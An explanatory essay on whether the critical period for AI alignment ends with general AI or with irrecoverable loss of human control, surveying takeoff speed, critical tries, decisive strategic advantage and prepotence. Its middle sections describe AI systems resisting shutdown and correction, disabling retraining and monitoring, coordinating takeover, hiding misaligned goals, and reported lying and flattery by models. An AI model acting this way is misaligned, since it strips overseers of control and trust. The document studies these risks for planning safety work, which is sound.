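# When the critical period for AI alignment ends: general intelligence or loss of human control

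## What it means for the critical period to end

The critical period for AI alignment is the time when alignment work can most change how advanced artificial intelligence turns out. Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and accept correction from them. Writers on AI risk often assume such a period exists without saying which event ends it. One candidate is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Another is the point when people permanently lose control of AI systems. These events could happen years apart, in either order.

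The choice between these end markers matters in practice because the end of the period is a deadline. A research programme, a career that begins with five years of training, or a law that needs several years to pass and take effect must produce usable results before then. Someone who takes AGI as the marker can use a forecast of AGI as the deadline. If loss of control is the true marker, that deadline will be too early or too late, and people may abandon slow work that would still have helped or begin long projects that cannot finish in time.

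### Alignment, general intelligence and control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), from an international group of more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that the humans in question may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The report defines AGI as a hypothetical system that performs at or above human level on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Other definitions set a lower bar, cover fewer tasks or use a different test, so two people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

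Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it misbehaves. Loss of control is harder to define. The main text of their report uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The glossary's condition, "no clear path to regaining control", differs slightly, since an extremely costly path may still be clear. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a looser definition, in which humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that this wording does not imply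 that the loss is irreversible.

A loss of human control can end the critical period by itself only if it is irrecoverable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme of emergency response on the difference between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". A recoverable loss is an emergency during the critical period, and alignment researchers might never be in greater demand than in the months after one. An irrecoverable loss need not be fatal. The same paper notes that outcomes beyond recovery would vary in severity, from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and would stay locked in indefinitely. The loss also need not happen in a single day, since *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that recent work treats loss of control as a matter of degree, while older work treated it as a threshold.

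"Loss of control" is also ambiguous about what people would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and argues that writers often imply the first leads to the second without showing how. It also argues that AI could cause enough disruption for humans to lose their influence, even if no AI system gained control of anything. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar possibility, passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control erodes. If the critical period is said to end with "loss of control", that could mean either event, and the two may happen at different times.

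### Internal and public deployment

Humans could lose control of an AI system in different places, depending on who is using it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is no longer in development and is performing tasks and generating value. Public deployment makes a system available to customers or to everyone.

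Internal systems often have wider access than public ones. A public chatbot cannot execute code on the developer's servers or modify its production systems, whereas an internal research system may be able to do both. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Outsiders know less about these internal systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, finds it unclear whether developers assess internal systems in the way they assess public ones, and predicts that they will discover many faults only after something has failed. The 2026 update of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have been used internally before their public release. A developer could therefore reach AGI, or lose control of a system,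 before the public had seen the system.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is AI's transition from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. A slow takeoff lasts years and has large effects along the way, while a fast one lasts days to months. Writers use these terms differently, however. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days, so a three-year takeoff is slow to some writers and moderate to him.

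In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion for slow takeoff that anyone could check against economic statistics. World output must double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should precede the first two-year doubling. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 per cent, so a slow takeoff would include several years of extraordinary growth before the first year of explosive growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical cases in which output had doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling in four times as many. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, a period with sparse records. The less certain one was around the beginning of agriculture. A fast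 takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be close to unprecedented.

The criterion measures total output, so a takeoff can count as fast even when AI output grows at a constant rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so AI growth alone has almost doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary human growth supplies the rest. This takeoff barely meets the criterion for a slow one. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is a third of human output. In the four years before that,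 AI has added only about a third to the total, so the takeoff counts as fast.

The choice of end marker matters more in a slow takeoff, because AGI and an irrecoverable loss of control could be years apart. In a takeoff of minutes to days, both could happen in the same week, and no one's plans would depend on which of them ended the critical period.

### Failure and success

The critical period can end in failure or in success. It ends in failure when alignment work comes too late, meaning that good results may still appear but nobody can apply them to the AI systems that matter. For a particular group of people, this can happen well before any visible catastrophe, at what some writers call the point of no return. The critical period ends in success when alignment work is no longer necessary because the AI systems in use reliably do what people intend, accept correction, and can be expected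 to pass these properties on to their successors.

The two endings call for different kinds of caution. A team that misjudges the date of failure wastes its effort, but one that wrongly believes it has succeeded stops work while the danger continues, and may discover its mistake only when correction no longer works. Stix and colleagues argue that even if the alignment problem were solved, ordinary malfunctions could still lead to loss of control, so preparation for emergencies would have to continue.

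Even for one kind of ending, the period when work is most needed and the period when it is still useful can end on different dates. People in the field use "crunch time" to mean a concentrated run of important decisions. *What's going on with crunch time*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests picturing all the decisions that affect the outcome of transformative AI spread out over time, each with its own importance and openness to influence. The decisions may fall in one cluster or several. Their importance may also decline gradually as humanity loses power, in which case no date stands out. The distribution may look different to someone in government than to someone at an AI company, and perhaps nobody will recognise the cluster while it lasts.

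Two other posts suggest that safety work could remain useful after its value peaks. *Slowing AI crunch time* reports a common claim that time is worth most shortly before developers deploy critical models. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* describes safety work done just before, or even after, people start using powerful AGI algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. If both are right, an hour's work could be most valuable around the arrival of AGI, which would then be a fair marker for the end of the peak, but the work could still have some value until control is beyond recovery.

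### When work is worth most

An hour of work can be worth much more at one time than at another, so knowing the deadline does not settle when to do the work. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) is the standard analysis of this question for risks that threaten humanity's whole future. One reason to delay is that the further off a threat is, the less people know about its form and about what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer, then learns that she would have achieved more by waiting, because another risk was more pressing or mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

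Four considerations favour working earlier. Correcting a wrong course helps more the earlier it happens. Self-improvement, such as getting an education or running an organisation better, brings benefits for all the time that remains. Growth compounds, so money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning that its stages must follow one another like the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra people working in parallel cannot replace the missing years. Ord was least sure of this last consideration, because his examples from business suggested a time scale of a couple of years at most.

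He concluded that the following decade should go mostly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with research on specific risks in the decades after. He thought research on specific risks done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could have ten times as much. He made exceptions for early technical research that helps to show whether a risk is credible, or that earns the field academic standing.

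Ord's schedule assumed, without argument, that the critical period ends when AGI arrives. He took survey medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI and inferred that most of the AI risk lay 25 to 35 years away. A shorter horizon weakens the case for waiting, and so would a loss of control well before AGI. An online forum revived the essay, which first appeared with the Global Priorities Project, in 2026, and a moderator asked readers whether the past decade's effort had gone to the right things. One commenter replied that the movement still lacked the talent and influence needed for big problems and had repeatedly depleted the sources of its own growth.

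### Short and long timelines

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, addresses the related question of which possible future to plan for. It compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A strategy's leverage in a given world is its expected impact if that world is the real one. For work to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens.

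People often claim that short timelines offer the most leverage, because fewer others are preparing for them and the risk is higher. Forethought accepts both points but counters that longer timelines allow resources to grow "before the critical period", a phrase the note does not define, and allow more time to understand the problem. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the funding and staff for this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six over the eight years between the first two scenarios.

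The note also gives rough estimates of the value of a future without takeover. Two estimators each multiplied four probabilities, including the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power and the chance that people with good enough values end up in charge. One got 0.21 for the 2027 world and 0.27 for the 2035 world, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their figures differ about fivefold, but both rate the 2035 future higher, by 29 and 54 per cent. Using the 54 per cent estimate, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should prefer to work on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.5 points. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start at once may meet that condition, and that funders probably do not. It thinks leverage against takeover is greatest at 2 to 10 years, and leverage for improving the future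 in other ways is greatest beyond 10. The estimators warn that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day, so the ranking is less reliable than the method.

Forethought sees a slower takeoff as one advantage of longer timelines. It would give funders more time in which they could pay for controlled AI researchers of about human level to work on the most important projects. This work can begin only once such AI exists, so if the work can still reduce the risk of takeover, the critical period cannot end when human-level AI arrives.

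### An illustration: a four-year research programme

In an example with invented numbers, a research programme takes four years and yields nothing usable until it is complete, and AGI arrives in year 6. A team that starts today finishes in year 4, which is in good time if the critical period ends when AGI arrives.

If people permanently lose control of AI systems in year 3, perhaps to a system that falls short of AGI, the team's results arrive a year too late, even though they arrive before AGI. If the loss instead comes in year 12, a second team could start in year 7, after AGI has arrived, and finish in year 11, leaving developers a year to apply its results. If the critical period ended when AGI arrived, the second team should never have started.

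The latest useful start is the year of the end marker minus the length of the programme:

| End marker | Year | Latest start for results by that year |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | 6 | Year 2 |
| Irrecoverable loss of control, early case | 3 | One year ago |
| Irrecoverable loss of control, late case | 12 | Year 8 |

In the late case, Ord's point about nearsightedness has some force, since a team could spend several years finding out which problem matters and still finish in time. In the early case, even a programme started today would finish too late. Extra staff will help only if the stages of the programme can run in parallel. Otherwise, the team has to find a shorter programme, or someone has to delay the loss of control.

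## The first general AI, or the first AI able to take over

The argument that the critical period ends with AGI consists of four linked claims: a general AI system can improve AI by doing AI research, the improvement is fast, the resulting systems can overpower people, and once they can, nobody can correct a mistake in how they behave. If all four hold, AGI and the permanent loss of control come so close together that a planner can treat them as one date, and alignment work that is unfinished when AGI arrives comes too late.

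### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published the core of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good raised the alignment problem for the first ultraintelligent machine, which he concluded would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

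Good's argument starts with a machine far better than any person at everything, whereas an AGI only has to match people. Those who think the critical period ends with AGI can answer that matching people is enough, because a developer with one system as good as a human AI researcher can run thousands of copies day and night. Total research effort then jumps even though no copy is better than a person.

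Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined the rate at which a system improves as optimisation power, the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort going into the next.

Suppose the system does all the research on its own improvement, so that the effort is proportional to its capability I. The ratio then gives dI/dt = cI/R, where R is recalcitrance and c is a constant. If R stays the same, capability grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. If R falls in proportion as capability rises, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and capability would become infinite at a definite date unless some physical limit prevented it. If R rises in proportion to capability,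 the system improves by the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Self-improvement therefore produces an explosion only if recalcitrance rises more slowly than capability.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives reasons in *The Problem* (2025) to expect little recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, around the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and, without using any record of human games, far surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI adds that connecting ten times as many chips can give an AI ten times as much computing power, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the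 human brain.

Go is a favourable case, however, because a program can play millions of games against itself and get an exact result from each. An AI researcher often has to wait for an expensive training run and then interpret the result. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls the step from automated AI research to superintelligence in every domain almost the default story of AI progress, but argues that automating research and development is not sufficient for it. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He thinks self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and that nobody knows which.

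Self-improvement might also slow down because the AI has an alignment problem of its own. If an AGI has goals, a more capable successor might not share them, so a prudent AGI might hold back from building one. But it might not have that choice. A developer could build a system to optimise AI architectures without giving it a coherent sense of self, and the system might not even represent the fact that one of those architectures is its own.

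### Why correction would stop working

The resulting systems could, almost by definition, overpower people. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, so people would be the weaker side in every respect that decides a conflict with it.

MIRI bases the claim about correction on goal-directed behaviour. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its tactics freely but always plays to win. It argues that AI able to complete long projects in an unpredictable world will need a similar persistence. Even without a survival instinct, such a system would treat a person who interferes with its project as an obstacle like any other. This includes developers who try to replace its goal, because almost any new goal is worse by the standard of the present one, and people who try to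 switch it off, because it can achieve very little once it has stopped running.

Developers can therefore correct a weak system as often as they like, but a system that becomes powerful while it still has the wrong goal has both a reason to prevent correction and the ability to do so. MIRI also expects that many alignment problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, which would leave developers no practice in solving them. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upwards of 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. That estimate depends on further premises about how badly present training methods instil goals. The argument that the critical period ends at AGI does not need those premises, because the period would end then whether the goals turned out well or badly.

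In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate AI at a level where misaligned operation would kill everyone. They can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a mistake on the critical try itself. The phrase has shaped the debate since.

Yudkowsky doesn't mention generality in any of his examples of a dangerous level of capability. One example is a system that can design molecular machines and whose developers have authorised it to build them. Another is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. An attempt at alignment is critical because of what would happen if it failed. The same is true in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It,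 Everyone Dies*, where "it" is a superintelligence able to take over the world. Strictly, then, the best-known proponents of the argument claim that AGI leads, probably soon, to a system that ends the critical period, not that AGI itself ends it. AGI is a proxy for that system, and how good a proxy depends on how fast AI improves after reaching the human level.

### The practical case for AGI as a deadline

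Even as a proxy, AGI can still be the best milestone to plan around, because forecasters can define it in advance, whereas people might recognise a permanent loss of control only afterwards. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it arrives by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045, based partly on extending the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A funder could plan around those dates and revise them whenever the trend changes.

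AGI also looks like a cautious choice for the end of the critical period, provided that nobody can permanently lose control of AI before AGI exists. But this choice leaves out useful time after AGI, and the dates are less certain than they look. Alexander's 25 per cent and 75 per cent dates are eighteen years apart, and a different definition of AGI would move all the dates.

### From general intelligence to takeover

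The longer the gap between AGI and AI that could take over, the more useful time would be wasted by treating AGI as the deadline. Alexander estimates when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that set out to eliminate them. He gives a 25 per cent probability that this comes within 3 years of AGI, 50 per cent within 10 years and 75 per cent within 50.

On these figures, a four-year research programme that begins the day AGI arrives would have between a 50 and 75 per cent chance of finishing in time.

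Alexander expects a gap between the first AGI and the first AI able to take over because he thinks intelligence alone is not enough for a takeover. He thinks it probably requires either AI that surpasses the greatest human experts and is widely adopted across the economy, or AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year, perhaps with less adoption. He does not know how much adoption the second would need. His median estimate is four years from AGI to AI better than human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, and ten years to AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and people lose the ability to stop AI in the late 2030s or early 2040s. He calls his estimate of the gap "hand-wavey" and notes that the gap could end early if a superhumanly persuasive AI talked people out of stopping it.

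The ability to take over could also arrive before general intelligence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the funder Open Philanthropy, describes the dangerous systems by three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model represents with reasonable accuracy what they would gain from power over people. A system with all three properties could still be poor at music, medicine or most office work, and it would then count as general under few definitions.

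Carlsmith's argument has six premises. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, the damage grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Sixth, this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six hold at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it above 10 per cent a year later. Because the fifth premise concerns the systems' combined effect, no single system needs to be able to defeat humanity. Carlsmith also gives less weight than earlier writers to extremely rapid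 progress and recursive self-improvement, the two claims that tie AGI most closely to takeover.

### When no single release decides the outcome

Much of the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book has concerned the same two claims. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to Clara Collier's critical review, holds that the book's core argument does not depend on a rapid intelligence explosion, although people at MIRI have talked about one since the organisation's early days. In a comment on the post, Collier conceded that she had made the book's view of takeoff sound too extreme, but maintained that its scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically discontinuous with earlier systems.

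Another commenter in that discussion agreed with Collier and explained the implications for the critical period. In a sudden takeoff, an experimental project becomes able to take over the world before anyone can fix it, so developers have to get one release right. In a slow takeoff, AI gains control gradually, across many systems and versions. Developers can release an imperfect system, see how it fails and correct the next one, as Microsoft did after the early version of its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in public. The commenter compared this to parents using genetic engineering to make each generation of children a little more able than the last. The enhanced people would eventually hold most positions of power, but there would be no day on which anyone created "the superhuman".

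If this is right, AGI is a poor marker for the end of the critical period because nothing in particular happens when it arrives. Some proponents of slow takeoff go further and argue that AGI may not be the relevant event. If AI that nobody calls general earned tens of trillions of dollars a year and did much of the world's research and administration, the systems that matter for human control would already be in place, and alignment work would have had to shape them before then.

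One of these proponents proposed testing the idea against revenue. On the slow view, general-purpose AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. The fast view sets no such minimum, so he assumed that on this view the change was equally likely to come at any point, on a logarithmic scale, between 10 million and 10 trillion dollars a year. His guess for 2023 revenue was 1 billion dollars, which is two of the six powers of ten into that range. The chance of revenue reaching that level before growth became explosive was therefore two-thirds on the fast view and nearly certain on the slow view, so the evidence favoured the slow view by a factor of 3/2. At 100 billion dollars, the factor would be 3.

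A believer in fast takeoff objected that his view implied nothing about the revenue of AI that falls short of AGI. Such AI might become as important as the internet and then level off. AGI, in his sense, would be able to invent new concepts, learn them permanently and keep building on them without going wrong. He thought it plausible that superintelligence would come only a couple of years after people generally knew how to build such a system. The two sides disagree more about how much the world will change before AGI than about AGI itself.

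Opinion may also have shifted towards a faster takeoff. According to a second-hand report by a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Christiano now gives only a 40 per cent chance to a slow takeoff by his own output-doubling criterion. A takeoff that fails the criterion could still last several years, so it would not imply a single decisive release.

### Whether correction keeps working in a slow takeoff

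In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) replies to the gradualists that a process can be gradual and still leave no chance to recover when it goes wrong. His example is the German invasion of France in 1940. German battalions crossed the border one after another, and French soldiers survived many individual mistakes, but France had no chance to observe the first battalion, learn how the new kind of war worked and rebuild its defences before the next one arrived. A project can fail beyond recovery even when errors in many of its parts are survivable.

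His other main example is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could receive software updates by radio, so engineers could repair some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna then pointed the wrong way, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Retraining, monitoring and shutdown play the same role for AI as the antenna did for Viking 1. People can use them to fix other errors only while they still work, and a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to disable them.

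A gradualist might reply that several powerful AI systems would keep each other in check, so one failure would not be final. Yudkowsky sees this as a way to succeed on the only try, because nobody would be left to improve the arrangement if it failed. He also doubts that good behaviour in weak systems is much evidence of how strong ones will behave. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because an intelligent borrower can tell that only the billion is worth stealing.

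Other researchers accept that there will be critical tries but dispute how much earlier work can improve the odds. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks wrote that each level of AI capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker systems can substantially change that probability. This preparation includes running alignment experiments, making the world harder to attack, and getting as much useful research as possible out of the weaker systems. Marks regards the size of the effect as a quantitative question, and the essay did not change his view of it. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly argues that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, provided that developers can handle the smaller step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

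Commenters there were less confident that developers are handling even the small changes. One pointed to OpenAI's o3, which had a reputation for lying, and to flattery in some versions of Claude. Another argued that Anthropic's methods for detecting misaligned goals depend on its models lacking the skills to hide them, so the results become weaker evidence as the models improve. If so, a developer could keep correcting visible faults for years while gradually losing the ability to detect misaligned goals.

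In Marks's picture, getting the first critical try right does not end the critical period, because a failure on any later try would still end it in catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that AI passes through five dangerous levels of capability, each with a 2 per cent chance of irrecoverable catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If people survive the first level, the remaining risk is still about 7.8 per cent, so most of the risk that alignment work could reduce comes after the first critical try. Halving the risk at every level, by preparing on weaker systems, would bring the original total down to about 4.9 per cent.

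Both camps have moved away from arguing about generality. Yudkowsky's answer explains why corrections might stop working at some point in a slow takeoff. The timing depends on how powerful AI systems are compared with the people trying to correct them, so an AGI running on a single developer's servers might still be easy to switch off.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) makes this comparison of power explicit by tying the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith takes the term from Bostrom's book and uses it to mean, roughly, that AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until AI has this advantage, people are safe from takeover whatever its goals. Afterwards, their safety depends on the AI not choosing to try, and the critical try is the first time that people rely on AI's motives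 in this way.

Whether the advantage belongs to one AI or to several makes a difference, so Carlsmith distinguishes four types:

| Type of advantage | Condition | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent would succeed if it tried, without other AI agents' cooperation | Yes, and they should aim to |
| Coordination | A set of agents would succeed by acting together, and is able to coordinate | Harder than avoiding a unilateral advantage |
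| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of agents all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still |
| Long-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of agents all sought it over a long period, even without coordinating | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith roughly counts AI instances as one "agent" if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcomes in the world, so a million copies of one model could together hold a unilateral advantage. Systems from different companies count as separate agents even if their goals happen to be similar.

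To prevent a unilateral advantage, the rest of the world has to stay strong enough relative to each agent. Carlsmith thinks this is possible if power remains distributed and defensive technology keeps improving, though it would be difficult if an agent started far ahead or improved itself very quickly. But much of the defence may itself consist of AI. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent security system, and supervising an AI assistant whose work no human understands may require another AI that understands it. Even if these AIs keep any one of them from taking over, they might be able to take over together.

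Carlsmith thinks that some set of agents will probably reach this position eventually if AI development continues unabated. People could delay it by relying more on tools that are not agents, on technology whose behaviour they can verify, and on defences that require fewer resources than attacks. They could also prevent the agents from communicating unmonitored. He considers these measures promising for systems somewhat more capable than people but difficult for highly superintelligent ones.

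Cutting communication between agents does not prevent correlated behaviour. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many agents at once. One agent's open attempt could have the same effect, because others might join in, hoping to share the power, or act before the authorities tightened control over all of them. Carlsmith therefore regards the short-term correlation type as harder to avoid than the coordination type.

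A simple case with three systems shows how the dates can differ. Suppose human defences have a strength of 5, each AI system has a strength of 3, and any system that does not join a takeover attempt stays neutral. No system can take over alone, since 3 is less than 5, but any two can do so together, since their combined strength is 6. System A, the first AGI, arrives in year 6, system B in year 8 and system C in year 9. Their developers keep them from communicating until year 10.

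In this world, no AI ever has a unilateral advantage. A short-term correlation advantage exists from year 8, because A and B could both seize power during the same crisis without agreeing to. A coordination advantage begins only in year 10. A long-term correlation advantage depends on how quickly people regain control. If A breaks out in January and B in July, and regaining control takes three months, people face a strength of 3 twice and win both times. If it takes nine months, the two attempts overlap and people lose. AGI arrives in year 6, before all of these dates, so a two-year project to speed up the response to a breakout could start the day AGI arrives and still finish in time.

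The outcome also depends on the others standing aside. If C defends people against A and B, the defence has a strength of 8 and the attempt fails. Alignment work on C alone could therefore remove A and B's advantage.

A bad outcome is not necessarily likely when AI first becomes able to take over. Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, yet nobody worries about it. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first try, such as the moon landing, by practising under similar but less dangerous conditions. He worries that AI systems may behave well only while the stakes are low, which would make such practice uninformative.

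### Irrecoverable steps without a decisive advantage

The forum user Linch, replying to Carlsmith in June 2024, thought that Carlsmith had conflated a critical try with one in which an AI has a decisive advantage. Such an advantage is one reason a try might be critical, but people can also take an irrecoverable step when no AI could yet take over. In Linch's example, people make unaligned AI systems integral to the world economy at time t and realise what they have done at t+5, when it is too late. The critical try was the decision to integrate them, even if people had protected themselves well against a military coup. Another commenter suggested calling a try critical whenever people start a new process that they are unlikely to stop, that might well go badly, and that would greatly raise the odds of disaster if it did. This definition includes processes that people could stop but will not.

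If Linch is right, the period in which alignment work can help may end before any of Carlsmith's four advantages exists. Once an economy cannot run without a certain kind of AI, it can no longer stop depending on that AI's goals, though the AI may not gain any of the advantages until years later.

On the same day another user, titotal, criticised the idea of a first critical try on different grounds. Titotal argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance that a try is critical. People can learn only that a try was not critical, when an AI rebels and loses. It is also unclear whether the AI's chance of success must be 50, 90 or 99 per cent for a try to be critical. The AI can also misjudge its chances. An overcautious system with hostile goals might do nothing on a first try that it could have won. People would count that as a success, and the AI might then attack several versions later.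 Titotal would drop the phrase "first critical try" and keep "decisive strategic advantage".

Carlsmith concedes part of this in a footnote to his essay. A takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so there may be no single moment when an AI gains a decisive advantage, only a series of systems with increasingly good chances. As a marker for the end of the critical period, a decisive advantage is therefore closer to the event that matters than AGI is, but harder to observe. Forecasters can agree on a test for AGI and run it, but the only direct test of whether an AI could take over the world is an attempt. Without one, people must infer the answer from the AI's capabilities and the strength of their own defences.

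### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed prepotence as a marker. They call an AI system or technology prepotent if it meets two conditions. Deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of living humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. A prepotent AI need not be general or try to take over.

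Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might make AI prepotent: running and developing technology without people, replicating quickly, and skill in dealing with people and institutions. Of these, replication depends least on general intelligence. People already struggle to contain viruses and insects, which are not intelligent, and a self-replicating AI technology that spread as fast could be equally hard to contain, which would make it prepotent even if it were not an AGI. An AGI would not be prepotent if it were confined to one building and its owners could cut the power.

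Prepotence also differs from a decisive strategic advantage. An AI has such an advantage if it would win a conflict, even if it never starts one, whereas deploying a prepotent technology is enough to transform the world. Linch's example of an economy built on unaligned AI might not be prepotent, since people might still be able to dismantle that economy if they all agreed to. In practice, cost or disagreement could prevent them, but neither counts under Critch and Krueger's definition.

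Even the deployment of prepotent AI would not necessarily end the critical period. An AI system can meet the definition even if people can still change the character of the transformation it causes, because that does not count as stopping it. For example, people might be unable to switch off a global network of AI systems but still able to influence the goals of its next versions. Alignment work could make a difference for as long as they had that influence.

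## The point of no return

The critical period can be defined as ending when people can no longer influence the outcome, whatever AI systems have done by then. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) proposed planning around this moment, which he called the point of no return. He defined it as the day when people who work on reducing AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI or any AI holds political power.

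Kokotajlo had career decisions in mind. Suppose someone expects AI to take over in fifteen years and spends the first six earning a doctorate. They may think they will have nine years to use it, but if the point of no return comes in year seven, they will have one. One reader with short timelines concluded that most plans to spend several years on credentials were a bad bet. Kokotajlo later added that a career decision should also allow for points of no return unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

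He noted that Toby Ord had said much the same about existential risks in general. Ord advised focusing on the time when people can still act, which may be long before the catastrophe if its effects are slow to appear, as with climate change.

### Three ways to lose influence early

In Kokotajlo's first example, a developer has built a superhuman AGI and kept it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will deploy unaligned systems, and only the first developer's AGI, which is also unaligned, could oppose those systems. The takeover itself might take years, but the point of no return, when people lose their chance to prevent it, comes after the first AGI is built and before anyone deploys one.

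The second example involves no AGI and does not require any AI system to misbehave. Weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and begun a slow takeoff. Capabilities are improving much faster than alignment techniques, and AI earns so much money that political opposition blocks attempts to slow progress or to keep AI out of positions of power. People wish they had done more alignment research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker. This situation is less final than Kokotajlo suggests, however, because an alignment technique that companies could adopt cheaply would still help. People can no longer delay AI progress, but that is decisive only if alignment research needs more time than they have left.

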